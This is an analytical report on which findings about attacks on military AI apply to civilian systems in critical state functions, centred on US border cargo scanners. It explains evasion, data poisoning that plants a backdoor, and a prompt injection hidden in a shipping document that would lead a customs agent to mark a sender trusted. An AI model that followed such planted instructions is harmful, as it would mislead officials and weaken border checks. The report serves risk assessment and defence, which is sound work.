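# Which security risks of military AI carry over to civilian AI in critical state functions

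## Critical state functions and the security analysis of military AI

Armed forces use image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, to look for vehicles in aerial footage of war zones. The US Defense Department began training such programs on drone video in 2017 under Project Maven. Customs authorities want similar software for cargo. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), X-rays lorries and cars at the border. In DHS's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Integration (NII-I) Anomaly Detection Algorithm Statement of Work (SOW)* (2023), a contract specification, CBP asked suppliers for algorithms that mark suspicious areas in the images, detect altered vehicles and check a load against its manifest. Defence researchers have studied how an enemy can hide a vehicle from a classifier, corrupt its training images or exploit its operators'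 trust. A customs service that plans to rely on such software needs to know which of these attacks could also be used against it.

A finding about military AI carries over when its causes are also present in the civilian system. Some of those causes are clearly present in the cargo scanner. Both programs learn from labelled pictures and face people who want to stay hidden and change their methods when they fail. CBP expects such changes, and the specification calls for a "continually learning and improving system which can adapt to adversarial adaptations".

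Customs officers can also check the software's output more easily than drone operators can. An officer who doubts it can bring a dog, push a videoscope into the load or have the lorry searched by hand, as Benedict (2026) told Congress in *Border Security* on behalf of its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A drone operator can seldom walk up to the vehicle on the screen. Border screening also involves far more work. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) reports that 13.0 million commercial vehicles entered the United States by land in fiscal year 2024. CBP scanned 27% of commercial vehicles that year, or roughly 3.5 million. If the software raised a false alarm on only one scan in a hundred (an assumed rate), officers would have about 35,000 extra lorries a year to inspect. Someone who wanted to clog the border, and had nothing to smuggle, could therefore disrupt trade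 by provoking alarms. The nearest battlefield equivalent is a decoy that makes the enemy waste a missile.

It is also unsettled how much of the checking will remain with officers. The 2023 specification's desired end state is a platform with "autonomous image analysis for low-risk trade and travel". MeriTalk's *CBP Seeks AI/ML Tools to Speed Border Image Analysis* summarises an April 2026 request to industry in which CBP instead described software that assigns risk scores while officers stay in the loop. According to the same request, there are already more scans than the available staff can read, which is a reason to expect pressure for more autonomous analysis. A CBP spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency was working with suppliers to move the algorithms already under contract from testing to operational readiness.

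### What counts as a critical state function

A critical state function is a task that the state performs or must guarantee, and whose failure would endanger lives, security or government itself. The definition includes tasks the state must guarantee because private companies own and operate much of the infrastructure behind energy, water, communications and medicine, as NATO (2026) points out in its guidance on public-private cooperation.

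The military alliance also maintains the handiest international list. Its leaders agreed seven baseline requirements for national resilience in Warsaw in 2016, and NATO's *Resilience, civil preparedness and Article 3* (2024) explains each of them:

1. continuity of government and of critical government services, such as the ability to take decisions and reach citizens in a crisis;
2. resilient energy supplies, with back-up plans;
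3. the ability to deal with uncontrolled movements of people and keep them clear of NATO's own deployments;
4. food and water supplies safe from disruption or sabotage;
5. the ability to deal with mass casualties and disruptive health crises;
6. civil communications that work under crisis conditions;
7. transport on which both NATO forces and civilian services can rely.

NATO (2026) reports that senior officials launched an update of the requirements in April 2026, but the alliance's July 2026 guidance still lists these seven.

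NATO's list is meant for defence planners and has no separate entries for finance or elections. The United States has a longer list. In 2019 its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published 55 "National Critical Functions", which include elections and the clearing of payments as well as electricity generation and water supply. Cargo screening does not fit neatly into either list. It comes under law enforcement on the American list, and on NATO's it falls somewhere between transport and the movement of people. In such cases the definition is a better guide than the headings, and an authority should ask what would happen if the function failed for a day, or failed unnoticed for a year. A benefits office meets the definition if people cannot buy food without its payments.

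The best official evidence of how much AI these functions contain comes from the inventories that US federal agencies must publish. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 3,611 uses at 56 agencies in the April 2026 inventory, 1,818 of them deployed or in pilot. The common types are text identification, pattern recognition, summarisation, predictive modelling and chatbots. Within DHS, Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 238 uses, of which 86 serve law enforcement. CBP alone reported 83 uses. Both CBP and the immigration enforcement agency use facial recognition extensively.

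These totals are a poor measure of growth. Global Government Forum gives 1,757 uses for 2024, which makes the rise 105%, but ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives about 2,133 for that year, which would make it 69%. When FedScoop asked whether agencies were using more AI or merely reporting it better, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution answered that it was "probably both and also NASA". The space agency reported 425 uses, which account for a good part of the increase.

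A more serious gap concerns commercial software. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House budget office's rules for the inventory, does not require agencies to list common off-the-shelf AI products individually unless the use is "high-impact". Agencies instead certify once a year that such uses exist, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from even this certification. The inventories therefore contain the least information about general-purpose assistants, which are the products that soldiers and civil servants are most likely to share. They also do not cover the private utilities that run most of the American power grid.

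### The systems and the ways to attack them

A classifier receives an input such as an X-ray image as a grid of numbers and computes a score for each category. It raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold set by the operator. Developers train it by adjusting its internal weights until its scores match the labels on a large set of past examples. It therefore identifies a tank or a parcel of heroin only by the patterns that happened to separate those labels, which explains many of its possible failures.

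Forecasting models predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's demand for electricity or the number of ambulance calls on a holiday weekend. Control models set one, such as the output of a generator or the pressure in a water main. They act through operational technology, the computers that control physical processes such as power, water and rail. People often have a few hours to notice a wrong forecast, but they may have no time to notice a wrong control signal before it takes effect.

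Language-model assistants draft, summarise and answer questions. They are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. For example, it might look up a case file, change an entry and send a letter. A decision-support system informs or recommends while a person formally decides. The cargo scanner is one as long as an officer reviews its alarms. The protection this review gives depends on the officer's independent judgement, which is eroded by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

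Any analysis of attacks starts with a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can access and what they can do. A smuggling ring wants one load to pass. It can choose how to pack the lorry and watch which lorries officers pull aside, but it will not normally see the software. A hostile state may want the crossing closed on a particular day and may have an insider at the supplier. A safeguard that is enough against the smugglers may be useless against the state, even though the classifier is the same.

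An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. If a classifier checks scanner images for contraband, the attacker needs an image that scores below the alarm threshold even though the contraband is still in the load. An army may try to get this effect with paint or netting, but a smuggler has to rearrange the load, because the scanner produces the image internally and the smuggler cannot alter it directly.

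Poisoning happens earlier, when someone tampers with the data from which a model learns. It can be used to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The classifier could do well in every acceptance test and then clear any lorry that carries a certain pattern of crates. Under CBP's specification, scans from the border flow into the agency's cloud, the agency passes images to contractors for training, and contractors are to retrain their models as the data drift. Every lorry that a smuggler sends through therefore adds an image to the pool from which later versions may learn. This gives the smuggler a way to influence the training data, but it is not enough for an attack, since one sender's share of the pool is minute and an attacker would also have to influence how the images are labelled.

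Language models have a particular weakness because they receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, with no firm barrier between the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them. For example, an attacker could add a sentence to a shipping document instructing an AI customs assistant to describe the sender as a trusted trader. An assistant that only writes summaries would produce a misleading one, but an agent with access to the trader register might change the sender's status.

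Authorities look for such weaknesses by red teaming, in which a team attacks a system as an adversary would in order to test it. Escalation here means a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not. It does not refer to "privilege escalation", the computing term for gaining extra access rights.

### Misuse, accident and structural risk

Peace and security researchers have also sorted the risks by how they arise. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) divide them into misuse, accident and structural risks in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

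Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology in a way that its makers did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. For example, criminals used Claude, the model of the US company Anthropic, to choose which data to steal, set the ransom and write the threats. An accidental risk is an unintended harm from the intended use. The system may fail, as when a self-driving car crashes, or it may cause harm while working exactly as designed, as with social media recommendation algorithms, whose success at serving users helped to polarise politics. Structural risks come from the spread of AI through a society rather than from any single system. Boulanin and colleagues mention people who lose skills and judgement because they leave too much to machines, and a supply chain in which outside firms label the training data, which gives attackers more places to strike.

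Much of what worries a customs service fits under these headings. If a scanner misses drugs because a new packing material looks unlike anything in its training data, that is an accident. If few officers can still read an X-ray image unaided after ten years, the problem is structural. A smuggler who deceives the scanner is harder to classify, since he does not use the system. Boulanin and colleagues discuss prompt injection under misuse, so they evidently mean the class to cover deception by outsiders, but the fit is loose. They study the harm civilian AI may do to international peace, whereas a customs service is concerned with what may happen to the AI it depends on.

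An older and more technical scheme is more useful for that purpose. *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, separates risks of the technology from risks to global security. The technology risks fall into three groups. Safety risks are limitations built into the systems, such as brittleness in unfamiliar conditions. Cybersecurity risks are deliberate attacks on a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Risks of human-machine interaction include automation bias. The global security risks are miscalculation, escalation and the proliferation of weapons.

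Puscas writes that the technological risks affect AI systems "across applications and domains of use", which is the best initial reason to expect military findings about them to hold elsewhere. The global risks depend on rival states and the use of force, so a benefits office will rarely if ever face them, though a ministry managing an international crisis might. Even a shared weakness can pose different risks, because the definition Puscas cites from the US standards institute NIST combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. The scanner and the drone may misread an image for the same reason, but the probability of an attack and the harm it would cause are quite different. The verdict on a finding may therefore be "as it stands", "with a different size", "by analogy only" or "not at all", rather than a simple yes or no.

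### Why the question arises now

Boulanin and colleagues observe that diplomatic talks on military and civilian AI run in separate forums. The negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, largely left out how civilian AI could be turned into a weapon, because military matters were beyond their scope. The talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, have dealt only with the military side. An official in charge of a civilian system must therefore gather warnings from documents written for other readers, and the legal line between military and civilian AI also differs from country to country. Researchers have already carried some ideas from civilian to military work, as Puscas did when she modelled her scheme partly on a classification of security risks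 for commercial space missions.

US military and civilian agencies now buy AI from some of the same companies. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts with OpenAI and Google, among others, for their advanced models. Within weeks the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, announced agreements to supply ChatGPT and Gemini across the government. When two buyers use the same underlying model, a flaw that a defence laboratory finds in it is likely to concern the civilian buyer too. But the two systems may not be equally exposed, because each buyer connects the model to its own data and tools, sets its own access rights and trains its own staff. A prompt injection that fails in one system may therefore empty a database in another.

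Civilian functions are also targets in a conflict. In December 2015, intruders in the control systems of Ukrainian electricity distributors cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Armed forces have also come to depend on civilian services so heavily that an enemy has a military motive to attack them. By NATO's figures, civilian assets provide around 90% of the transport for large military operations, commercial firms supply over 70% of the satellite communications used for defence, and local commercial infrastructure and services provide about 75% of host-nation support for the alliance's operations. During the Cold War, governments owned many of the railways, ports and power grids and could hand them over to NATO control in a crisis. Today, an AI system that schedules freight trains may belong to a private operator who bought it with delays and ticket fraud in mind, but in a war its threat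 model would have to include a foreign army.

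## Collecting the military findings and grading their evidence

Armed forces publish little about how their own AI systems fail, so most of what a civilian authority can read comes from other institutions. Government research agencies, such as Sweden's FOI and Norway's FFI, run studies with officers and military staff. Think tanks interview officials and hold closed workshops. University centres follow the computer science more closely but usually lack inside access. Military journals mostly review what others have found.

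The same experiment therefore appears in several documents, usually with less detail than in the original. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, has only one sentence on a demonstration by the US Army Research Laboratory, in which stickers on vehicles kept AI systems from recognising them as military targets in both towns and forests. A customs service would want to know whether the forest was real or computer-generated, how far away the camera was and how many sticker designs failed. Only the laboratory's own paper can supply these details, so that is the document to find and grade.

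### Four grades of evidence

Four grades are enough to sort the findings. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. Incident in use: a system fails, or someone attacks it, in real operation. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to recognise her, a case cited by Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*.
2. Field test: researchers try a system with real equipment or its intended users, in conditions close to those of its work. FOI tried out a language model for military planning in two studies with 71 participants, the first of them on a training programme for specialist officers, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI*, a trade-press article.
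3. Simulation or laboratory result: researchers produce the effect in an artificial setting. One team found that a pair of multi-coloured glasses greatly reduced the accuracy of facial recognition, as Comiter also mentions.
4. Argument: experts reason from experience, analogy or scenarios, without a test. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, used interviews, a workshop and scenarios to judge how enemies might attack the alliance's AI.

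A laboratory result can show that a weakness exists, and a field test can show that it persists in bad weather and with busy users. Only an incident can show that somebody had the means and a reason to exploit it, or that the system fails without an attacker. An argument establishes none of this, though it may help the customs service decide what to test.

The grade measures the strength of the evidence for a finding, not the finding's relevance. FOI's trial ranks above the experiment with the glasses, but it tested whether a planning tool helps officers and did not cover attacks. The glasses experiment is more relevant to a border force that relies on facial recognition.

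It is also better to grade single claims than whole documents, because one document can mix claims of different strength. The Uber crash is strong evidence that an AI system can fail fatally on a public road. Comiter's further claim that the crash is a harbinger of what deliberate attackers could achieve is an argument, and he concedes that it is unclear whether anything about the pedestrian's appearance caused the failure. In Kunertova's report, the remark that jamming of satellite navigation shapes the fighting in Ukraine comes from a real war, but jamming deprives a receiver of its signal and does not deceive a trained model. Her workshop participants' ranking of possible responses to an imagined drone attack is evidence only of what they thought.

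Evidence grades also become outdated. A field test of a 2019 image classifier may be weak evidence about a language-model assistant that an agency bought last spring. An analyst should therefore record the date of each finding, the system involved and the attacker's access, because the later judgement on whether the finding carries over depends on all three.

### Comiter's joint study of military and civilian targets

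Comiter wrote his study for Harvard's Belfer Center while he was a doctoral student in computer science at the university. It is an early attempt to examine military and civilian targets together. He picked five areas he thought AI attacks would affect first: content filters on social networks, the military, law enforcement, commercial systems that take over human tasks, and civil society. The commercial systems included customs kiosks and automated identity checks at airports.

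Comiter observed that police and armed forces use AI for many of the same purposes but differ in ways that change the risk. Armed forces like to reuse expensive data, and Comiter argued that if an enemy steals or corrupts one shared dataset, every system trained on it is in danger. An enemy with a working attack may also save it for a decisive moment, so the system appears healthy until then. Police forces are mostly small and buy ready-made products from many different suppliers. Few of them can insist on strict security terms, and they guard their data less well than armed forces do. Comiter concluded that police would be easier to attack, and suggested that the Department of Homeland Security might help to unify purchasing and security standards.

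This argument is inferred from how the organisations work, and part of it is out of date. Comiter described two possible futures for commercial AI. In one, each company builds its own system, and an attack on one seldom works on the others. In the other, which he called a monoculture, many companies share a model from a single supplier, who can afford better protection but whose failure harms them all. The Defense Department and civilian agencies now buy models from the same few companies, so the second future fits the government's language-model assistants fairly well, but it fits specialised software such as the cargo classifier less well.

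Comiter's opening example also goes further than the experiment it cites. In the example, a terrorist uses a few pieces of tape to turn a stop sign into a green light "in the eyes of a self-driving car". In the 2018 experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, stickers made a classifier read the stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The experiment involved no self-driving car, and the city-wide traffic chaos Comiter describes is a scenario, so the opening pages count as an argument rather than a field test.

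Comiter proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes to counter such attacks, modelled on the payment-card industry's rules for protecting transactions. An organisation would assess the risk of attack before building a system, change its IT to make attacks harder while running the system, and keep a plan ready in case an attack succeeded. The first stage centred on a suitability test with five questions: what value the system adds, how easily someone could attack it, what damage an attack would cause, what would be lost by doing without the system, and whether there are alternatives that use no AI.

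The answers can rule AI out or limit how far people rely on it. Comiter's example of a poor candidate is a classifier that identifies enemy aircraft by their radar signatures. The enemy owns the aircraft, so it can record the signatures, build a copy of the training data and practice deceiving the classifier without breaking into a computer. An extremist-content filter is just as easy to attack but passes the test, because the social network is no worse off if the filter fails than if it had none, and people cannot read every post.

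Comiter wanted regulators to make compliance compulsory for all government uses of AI, for companies that sell AI to the government and for high-risk private uses. The US standards institute NIST issued a general framework for managing AI risks in 2023, but it is voluntary. The EU AI Act comes closer to his proposal because it requires providers of high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This resemblance does not prove that his proposal influenced either text. An authority would have to check its own regulator's rules to find out whether they include such a programme.

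Comiter and Kunertova disagree about whether AI creates new kinds of vulnerability. Kunertova holds that it doesn't, but that the consequences change once commanders depend on the system. According to Comiter, attacks on AI differ fundamentally from ordinary cyberattacks because they exploit the way models learn, which nobody can patch. The disagreement matters to any authority that already has a cybersecurity department. A customs service, for example, can extend its existing controls if Kunertova is right, but those controls leave the main weakness in place if Comiter is.

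Much of the disagreement disappears when the attacks are considered separately. A thief who wants a copy of the model normally has to break into a computer, as do many people who want to tamper with its training data. Comiter accepts that ordinary defences help against such break-ins. He has the better case on evasion attacks, because a smuggler who rearranges a load to evade detection doesn't break into a computer, so a firewall won't stop him.

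### Whether national literatures treat defence and civilian functions together

A finding is easier to reuse where the same people already study defence and civilian state functions together. The search for this comparison covered Nordic documents but not official military studies from the United States, Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia, India or Japan, so a country's absence below does not mean its government has published nothing.

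Sweden's "total defence" combines military and civil defence in one planning system, from peacetime to war. The Swedish Armed Forces' *The Strategic Environment and Planning Assumptions for Swedish Total Defence*, which covers 2025 to 2030, gives public bodies and companies a common picture of how a military conflict might unfold. It treats military investment and the resilience of vital civilian functions as parts of the same task. FOI, whose Swedish name means "the total defence research institute", works for both military and civil defence, so a brigade and a power company can get advice from the same researchers.

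FOI tried to extend this arrangement to AI. In 2025 a government commission published a roadmap for AI in Sweden, which proposed an AI safety institute, set up as a new public agency with its own fund for outside research. In its formal reply, *Remissvar gällande AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2 June 2025), FOI agreed that AI safety is ultimately a matter for public authorities but advised against founding another one. It proposed that the state build the institute's work partly on FOI's existing research into AI in safety-critical uses, and that FOI lead the coordination. It also proposed central roles for the civil contingencies agency, the signals-intelligence agency, the procurement agency for defence materiel, the armed forces, the security service and the police.

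FOI gave two main reasons: it already connects basic research with the practical needs of defence and public security, and it can combine civilian and military work while protecting secrets. It also complained that the commission had not mentioned its work, and warned that the state might waste money by ignoring that work. FOI wanted established funding bodies to manage the research fund, and argued that an organisation that does research in the field should not also award the grants.

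FOI was arguing for its own budget and influence, so its reply should be treated as coming from an interested party. The reply contains no example of a military finding that proved true of a civilian system. The proposal still has practical merit for the customs service, because researchers who test a classifier for the army and then for the border would know which differences between the two mattered, while an outsider comparing two published reports has to guess.

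The Swedish government adopted a national AI strategy in February 2026 (Swedish Ministry of Finance, *Sweden’s AI Strategy in five minutes*, 2026). On 9 July, it gave a large share of the work on AI and cybersecurity to another agency, FRA, which handles signals intelligence. Under that decision (Swedish Government, *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet*, 2026), FRA is to coordinate the national response to AI-driven cyber threats through the National Cyber Security Centre, serve as the contact point for companies that make advanced models, and help analyse the risks and dependencies that come with using such models in cybersecurity. This mandate is narrower than the safety-critical research that FOI had hoped to lead, but it too puts an agency under the defence ministry in charge of a task that covers civilian society.

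Practical projects also bring military and civilian organisations together. According to AI Sweden's *New initiative to strengthen Swedish cybersecurity* (2026), the national AI centre is working with the Army Staff, the National Cyber Security Centre and companies on ways to quickly identify and manage threats to critical infrastructure. Any lessons from that project should reach civilian operators directly, rather than through the military literature.

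In Norway the borrowing has gone in the opposite direction, from civilian to military use. *Modenhet for kunstig intelligens i forsvarssektorens støttevirksomhet* (Waage and Hemnes, 2024), a study for the defence research institute FFI, examines how ready two military organisations, one for logistics and one for materiel, were to use AI. Waage and Hemnes interviewed staff and analysed internal documents, and found that readiness was low. They also expected many existing civilian applications to suit this work. They explain that AI performs best on narrow tasks in orderly surroundings where mistakes have minor consequences. Combat units face confusing surroundings, difficult legal questions and enemies who try to sabotage their systems, but these problems affect the support services less.

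This distinction is useful to civilian analysts because it divides military AI by the conditions of its use. Military support work took up about 60% of the Norwegian defence sector's staff time in 2018, and much of it resembles the work of any large public body. A benefits office may therefore learn more from a study of army logistics than from a study of drones. The comparison fails where the civilian function faces determined enemies of its own, as the customs service does.

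American work is more divided. Comiter covers soldiers and police together, but Kunertova, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, discusses civilian systems such as commercial satellites and data centres mainly because armed forces depend on them. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, is a good source of joint advice because it has issued guidance on AI security with the civilian cybersecurity agency.

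On Britain, the Nordic documents offer only a reference to a programme called Cyber Shield. Nordic Defence Sector's *FRA and the Swedish Armed Forces to develop AI against cyber threats* names it as one of the examples the Swedish government had in mind when it asked FRA and the armed forces to develop an AI-supported cyber defence for the country. Cyber Shield is about using AI to defend networks, so it may reveal little about how AI systems themselves fail.

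### The EU AI Act's military exclusion

EU law treats military and civilian AI differently. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Later amendments changed other paragraphs of the article but not this exclusion.

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that whether the Act applies depends on the purpose of the system, regardless of who uses it. The Act does not cover a private company that identifies faces for an intelligence agency for reasons of national security. It does apply to a police force that uses the same software to look for criminals, and to the EU's own security agencies, including Europol and the border agency Frontex.

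According to Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, which explains the exclusion of military systems, a military system comes under the Act when someone uses it, even temporarily, for civilian, humanitarian, law-enforcement or public-security purposes. If an army lent its image classifier to a customs service for a few months during a crisis, the customs service would be responsible for making sure that the classifier complies. The Commission adds that anyone who believes a system already complies must verify this before using it.

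If the manufacturer had offered the classifier to both armies and customs services from the start, the Act would apply and the manufacturer would have to ensure compliance. The Act would still not cover the army's use of its copy for military purposes, nor its military use of a product made for civilians. Two copies of the same program may thus come under different rules, and the Act's classification of the particular use determines how heavy the civilian duties are.

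The word "exclusively" is in the binding text, but the recital only guides its interpretation, and the Commission's guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. The boundary between national security, which the Act excludes, and public security, which it covers, is also disputed. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that EU law defines the two similarly. The EU's Court of Justice distinguishes them by treating threats to national security as grave and either present or foreseeable, and threats to public security as general and permanent. A developer can hardly know in advance which kind of threat a border scanner will be used against.

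Vogiatzoglou also doubts that the whole exclusion would survive a legal challenge. In a 2020 ruling, the Court limited the national-security exception to what governments do without private companies, but the Act exempts companies as well. Civil-society groups fear that governments will stretch the exception to areas such as border management. In its guidelines, however, the Commission calls for a narrow reading of the exclusions, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A customs service whose ministry labels its scanners a matter of national security should therefore not assume that they are exempt.

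The exclusion also limits the evidence available. A company that sells only to armed forces does not have to produce the documents that the Act requires for high-risk civilian systems. When a customs service starts using such a product at the border, it may have to ask for robustness tests that nobody has run or whose results are secret. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* recommends using the Act's criteria as a benchmark for military systems even where they are not compulsory. If armed forces did this, civilian authorities could reuse their findings much more easily.

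### How the sources lean

Secrecy distorts the record most. An army that discovers a successful attack on its AI has good reason to keep quiet, and so does the attacker, who may want to use it again. Kunertova advises NATO to display its resilience while hiding its sensitive AI systems. Her workshop was off the record, so readers cannot tell which participants held which opinion. Because of this secrecy, the published literature will contain fewer incidents than have occurred, and the absence of a known attack on a kind of system is weak evidence that the system is safe. Secrecy affects laboratory results less, because academic researchers build their careers on publishing them, but those results are biased toward successful attacks, which make better papers than failed ones.

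Advocacy mostly affects evidence in the lowest grade. Comiter used the example of the terrorist with the tape to persuade lawmakers to act, and the groups that criticise the AI Act's exclusion are campaigning for a stricter law. These motives don't make the claims false, but the customs service should look for the experiment or legal text that supports them before it spends money.

Funding and institutional ties could bias these findings in different directions. FOI, a research agency, warned of a danger while also asking for funds to study it. Kunertova's study was a joint project with the office of NATO's chief scientist, and its recommendations are addressed to NATO's leaders. FOI also had reason to report that the planning model it tested works, because it had developed the model itself on commission from the armed forces. The trial is more credible because FOI also reported several limitations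 of the technology, but a test by someone with no stake in the model would be stronger evidence.

Most sources that are easy to find are in English. FOI's reply to the AI commission is in Swedish, where the word *säkerhet* means both safety and security, so a search for either English term may miss it and a translation may use the wrong one. Waage and Hemnes provide an English summary, but it omits their remark that sabotage is less of a concern in support work, which is the point a civilian analyst most needs. The gap is wider for an authority whose threat model includes a hostile state, because that state's officers probably write about attacking AI in their own language. The authority should budget for a translator before concluding that no such writing exists.

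## Testing whether a finding carries over

Even after a finding has been graded, an analyst still has to check whether it applies to a different system. The US Army's stickers kept image classifiers from recognising military vehicles. That result could apply to a customs service's cargo scanner, or to a hypothetical roadside camera whose software sorts the queue by type of vehicle. To find out, the analyst splits the finding into four parts (the attacker, the weakness in the model, the operating conditions and the harm) and compares each with the civilian system. Comparing whole systems is quicker but tends to go wrong, because a drone and a border post can differ in nearly every way and still share the one feature that makes the attack work.

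### The four-part comparison

For the roadside camera, the comparison might look like this:

| Part | What to compare | Army classifier | Roadside camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Motive, skill, access | An enemy who can cover his own vehicles and wants them to survive | A smuggler who can cover his own lorry and wants it to pass as another type |
| Weakness | The feature of the model that makes the attack possible | Reliance on surface patterns in photographs | The same |
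| Operating conditions | Time pressure, human checks, reversibility | Minutes to decide, no close look, a strike is final | An officer can walk up to the lorry and call it back until it leaves |
| Harm | What follows from a success | A missed target, or a strike on the wrong one | One lorry avoids an inspection |

The comparison starts with the weakness, because the attack cannot work without it. The cargo scanner's classifier also relies on patterns in images, but a vinyl sticker hardly shows up in an X-ray, so the sticker attack would not work on it.

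The analyst should assess an attacker's motive, skill and access separately. A hostile state has the skill to attack a benefits office but may have no reason to. A claimant who wants a larger payment has a motive, and he has access because the office invites him to send in documents, but he usually lacks the skill. The analyst should record which element is missing, because the attacker may gain it later.

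Research papers often describe operating conditions poorly. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) compare research with practice in *SoK*, a review of 226 sources on AI in critical infrastructure for the Australian science agency CSIRO. Researchers tend to test offline, with models they can inspect and attackers whose abilities they fixed in advance. Operators run their systems around the clock, have little time for tests and often depend on suppliers who do not let them look inside the model. Thapa and colleagues therefore want to measure the time from the first unsafe behaviour until somebody contains it, including the time people need to believe the alarm and agree on what to do. If a laboratory reports only a detector's accuracy, the customs service has to work out for itself how long its scanner could go on clearing the wrong lorries.

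The harm nearly always has to be estimated again for civilian use, because it depends on what the civilian function does, how soon anyone would notice the failure and whether the authority could undo it. If a benefits office wrongly withholds a family's payment, it can pay the money a month later, but the family may have lost its home by then.

### The four verdicts

Once the analyst has compared the parts, the finding receives one of four verdicts:

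- As it stands: the weakness is present, and no difference in the other parts would change the conclusion. The authority can use the finding, including its numbers, without adjustment.
- With a different size: the weakness is present and somebody could exploit it, but the attack would succeed more or less often, or do more or less harm. The authority keeps the explanation and estimates the numbers again.
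- By analogy only: the civilian system has a similar weakness, or an attacker would have to reach the same weakness by another route. The finding suggests something to test but is no evidence of how the test would end.
- Not at all: a cause that the attack needs is absent, and nothing comparable takes its place.

The sticker finding carries over to the roadside camera, but the size of the effect differs. It carries over to the cargo scanner only by analogy. The customs service has reason to test whether a rearranged load can have the same effect in an X-ray image as a sticker has in a photograph, but it cannot assume so. The finding does not carry over to a chatbot that answers questions about tariffs, because the chatbot does not process images.

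The verdict "as it stands" will be rare for success rates and more common for claims that something is possible. If an army shows that a language model can be made to follow hidden instructions, a customs service using the same model should accept that claim unchanged, even if the attack would work half as often in its own system. The same document can therefore receive one verdict for the claim that an attack is possible and another for its success rate, just as it can receive two grades of evidence.

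The conclusion that a finding does not carry over at all needs the most careful justification, because it ends the inquiry. The analyst should name the cause of the military risk that is missing from the civilian system, so that a later analyst can reopen the question if the system changes, for example if the supplier adds image recognition to a chatbot.

Published methods cover parts of this procedure. In *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository*, Carroll uses two public catalogues, one of AI risks and one of attacks on AI systems, to match weaknesses with attackers' tactics. Carroll treats defence as one sector among many and applies the catalogues to the sectors, rather than applying findings from one sector to another. Thapa and colleagues address the question more directly. They accept evidence from other safety-critical settings only if the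 security mechanism also applies to infrastructure. This is the right condition, but they give no way to test whether it is met.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws. *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that one group of scores covers the qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and for every user, while another covers those that depend on a particular user's environment. NIST's vulnerability database, NVD, publishes the first group and leaves each organisation to add the second. This division works less neatly for AI than for ordinary software, because two copies of a program contain the same flaw, but two classifiers built to the same design may have learned different patterns.

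None of these methods tests whether a finding about military AI also holds for civilian AI, though such a method may exist elsewhere. The four-part comparison therefore combines threat modelling with the study of external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it.

### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers may move a causal result from one population to another. In their example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles has measured the effect of a treatment in every age group, and the researchers want to know its average effect in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, nobody has to repeat the trial. The researchers take the Los Angeles result for each age group, multiply it by that group's share of New York's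 population, and add up the products:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x),z) P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. P is a probability in Los Angeles and P* a probability in New York. The expression do(x) means the experimenters assigned the treatment instead of observing who chose to take it, and Σz means adding the results for all age groups.

For an attack on AI, x can be the attack, y its success and z a condition such as whether a person checks the output. P refers to the military system and P* to the civilian one. For example, an invented attack might succeed in 60% of cases without a human check and in 10% of cases with one. If 80% of the military cases go unchecked, the average success rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. If the civilian system uses the same model but only 20% of its cases go unchecked, that difference alone lowers the rate to 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 ×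 10% = 20%.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

1. Within each group, the effect is the same in both places. In the example, a check must stop as many attacks at the border as in the army, and no other difference between the two systems may affect success.
2. The military test covered every condition that occurs in the civilian system. If the army tested only unchecked cases, there is no 10% to reweight.
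3. The civilian authority knows how common each condition is in its own work.
4. The attack does not influence the condition. A treatment cannot change a patient's age, but an attacker may be able to avoid a check.

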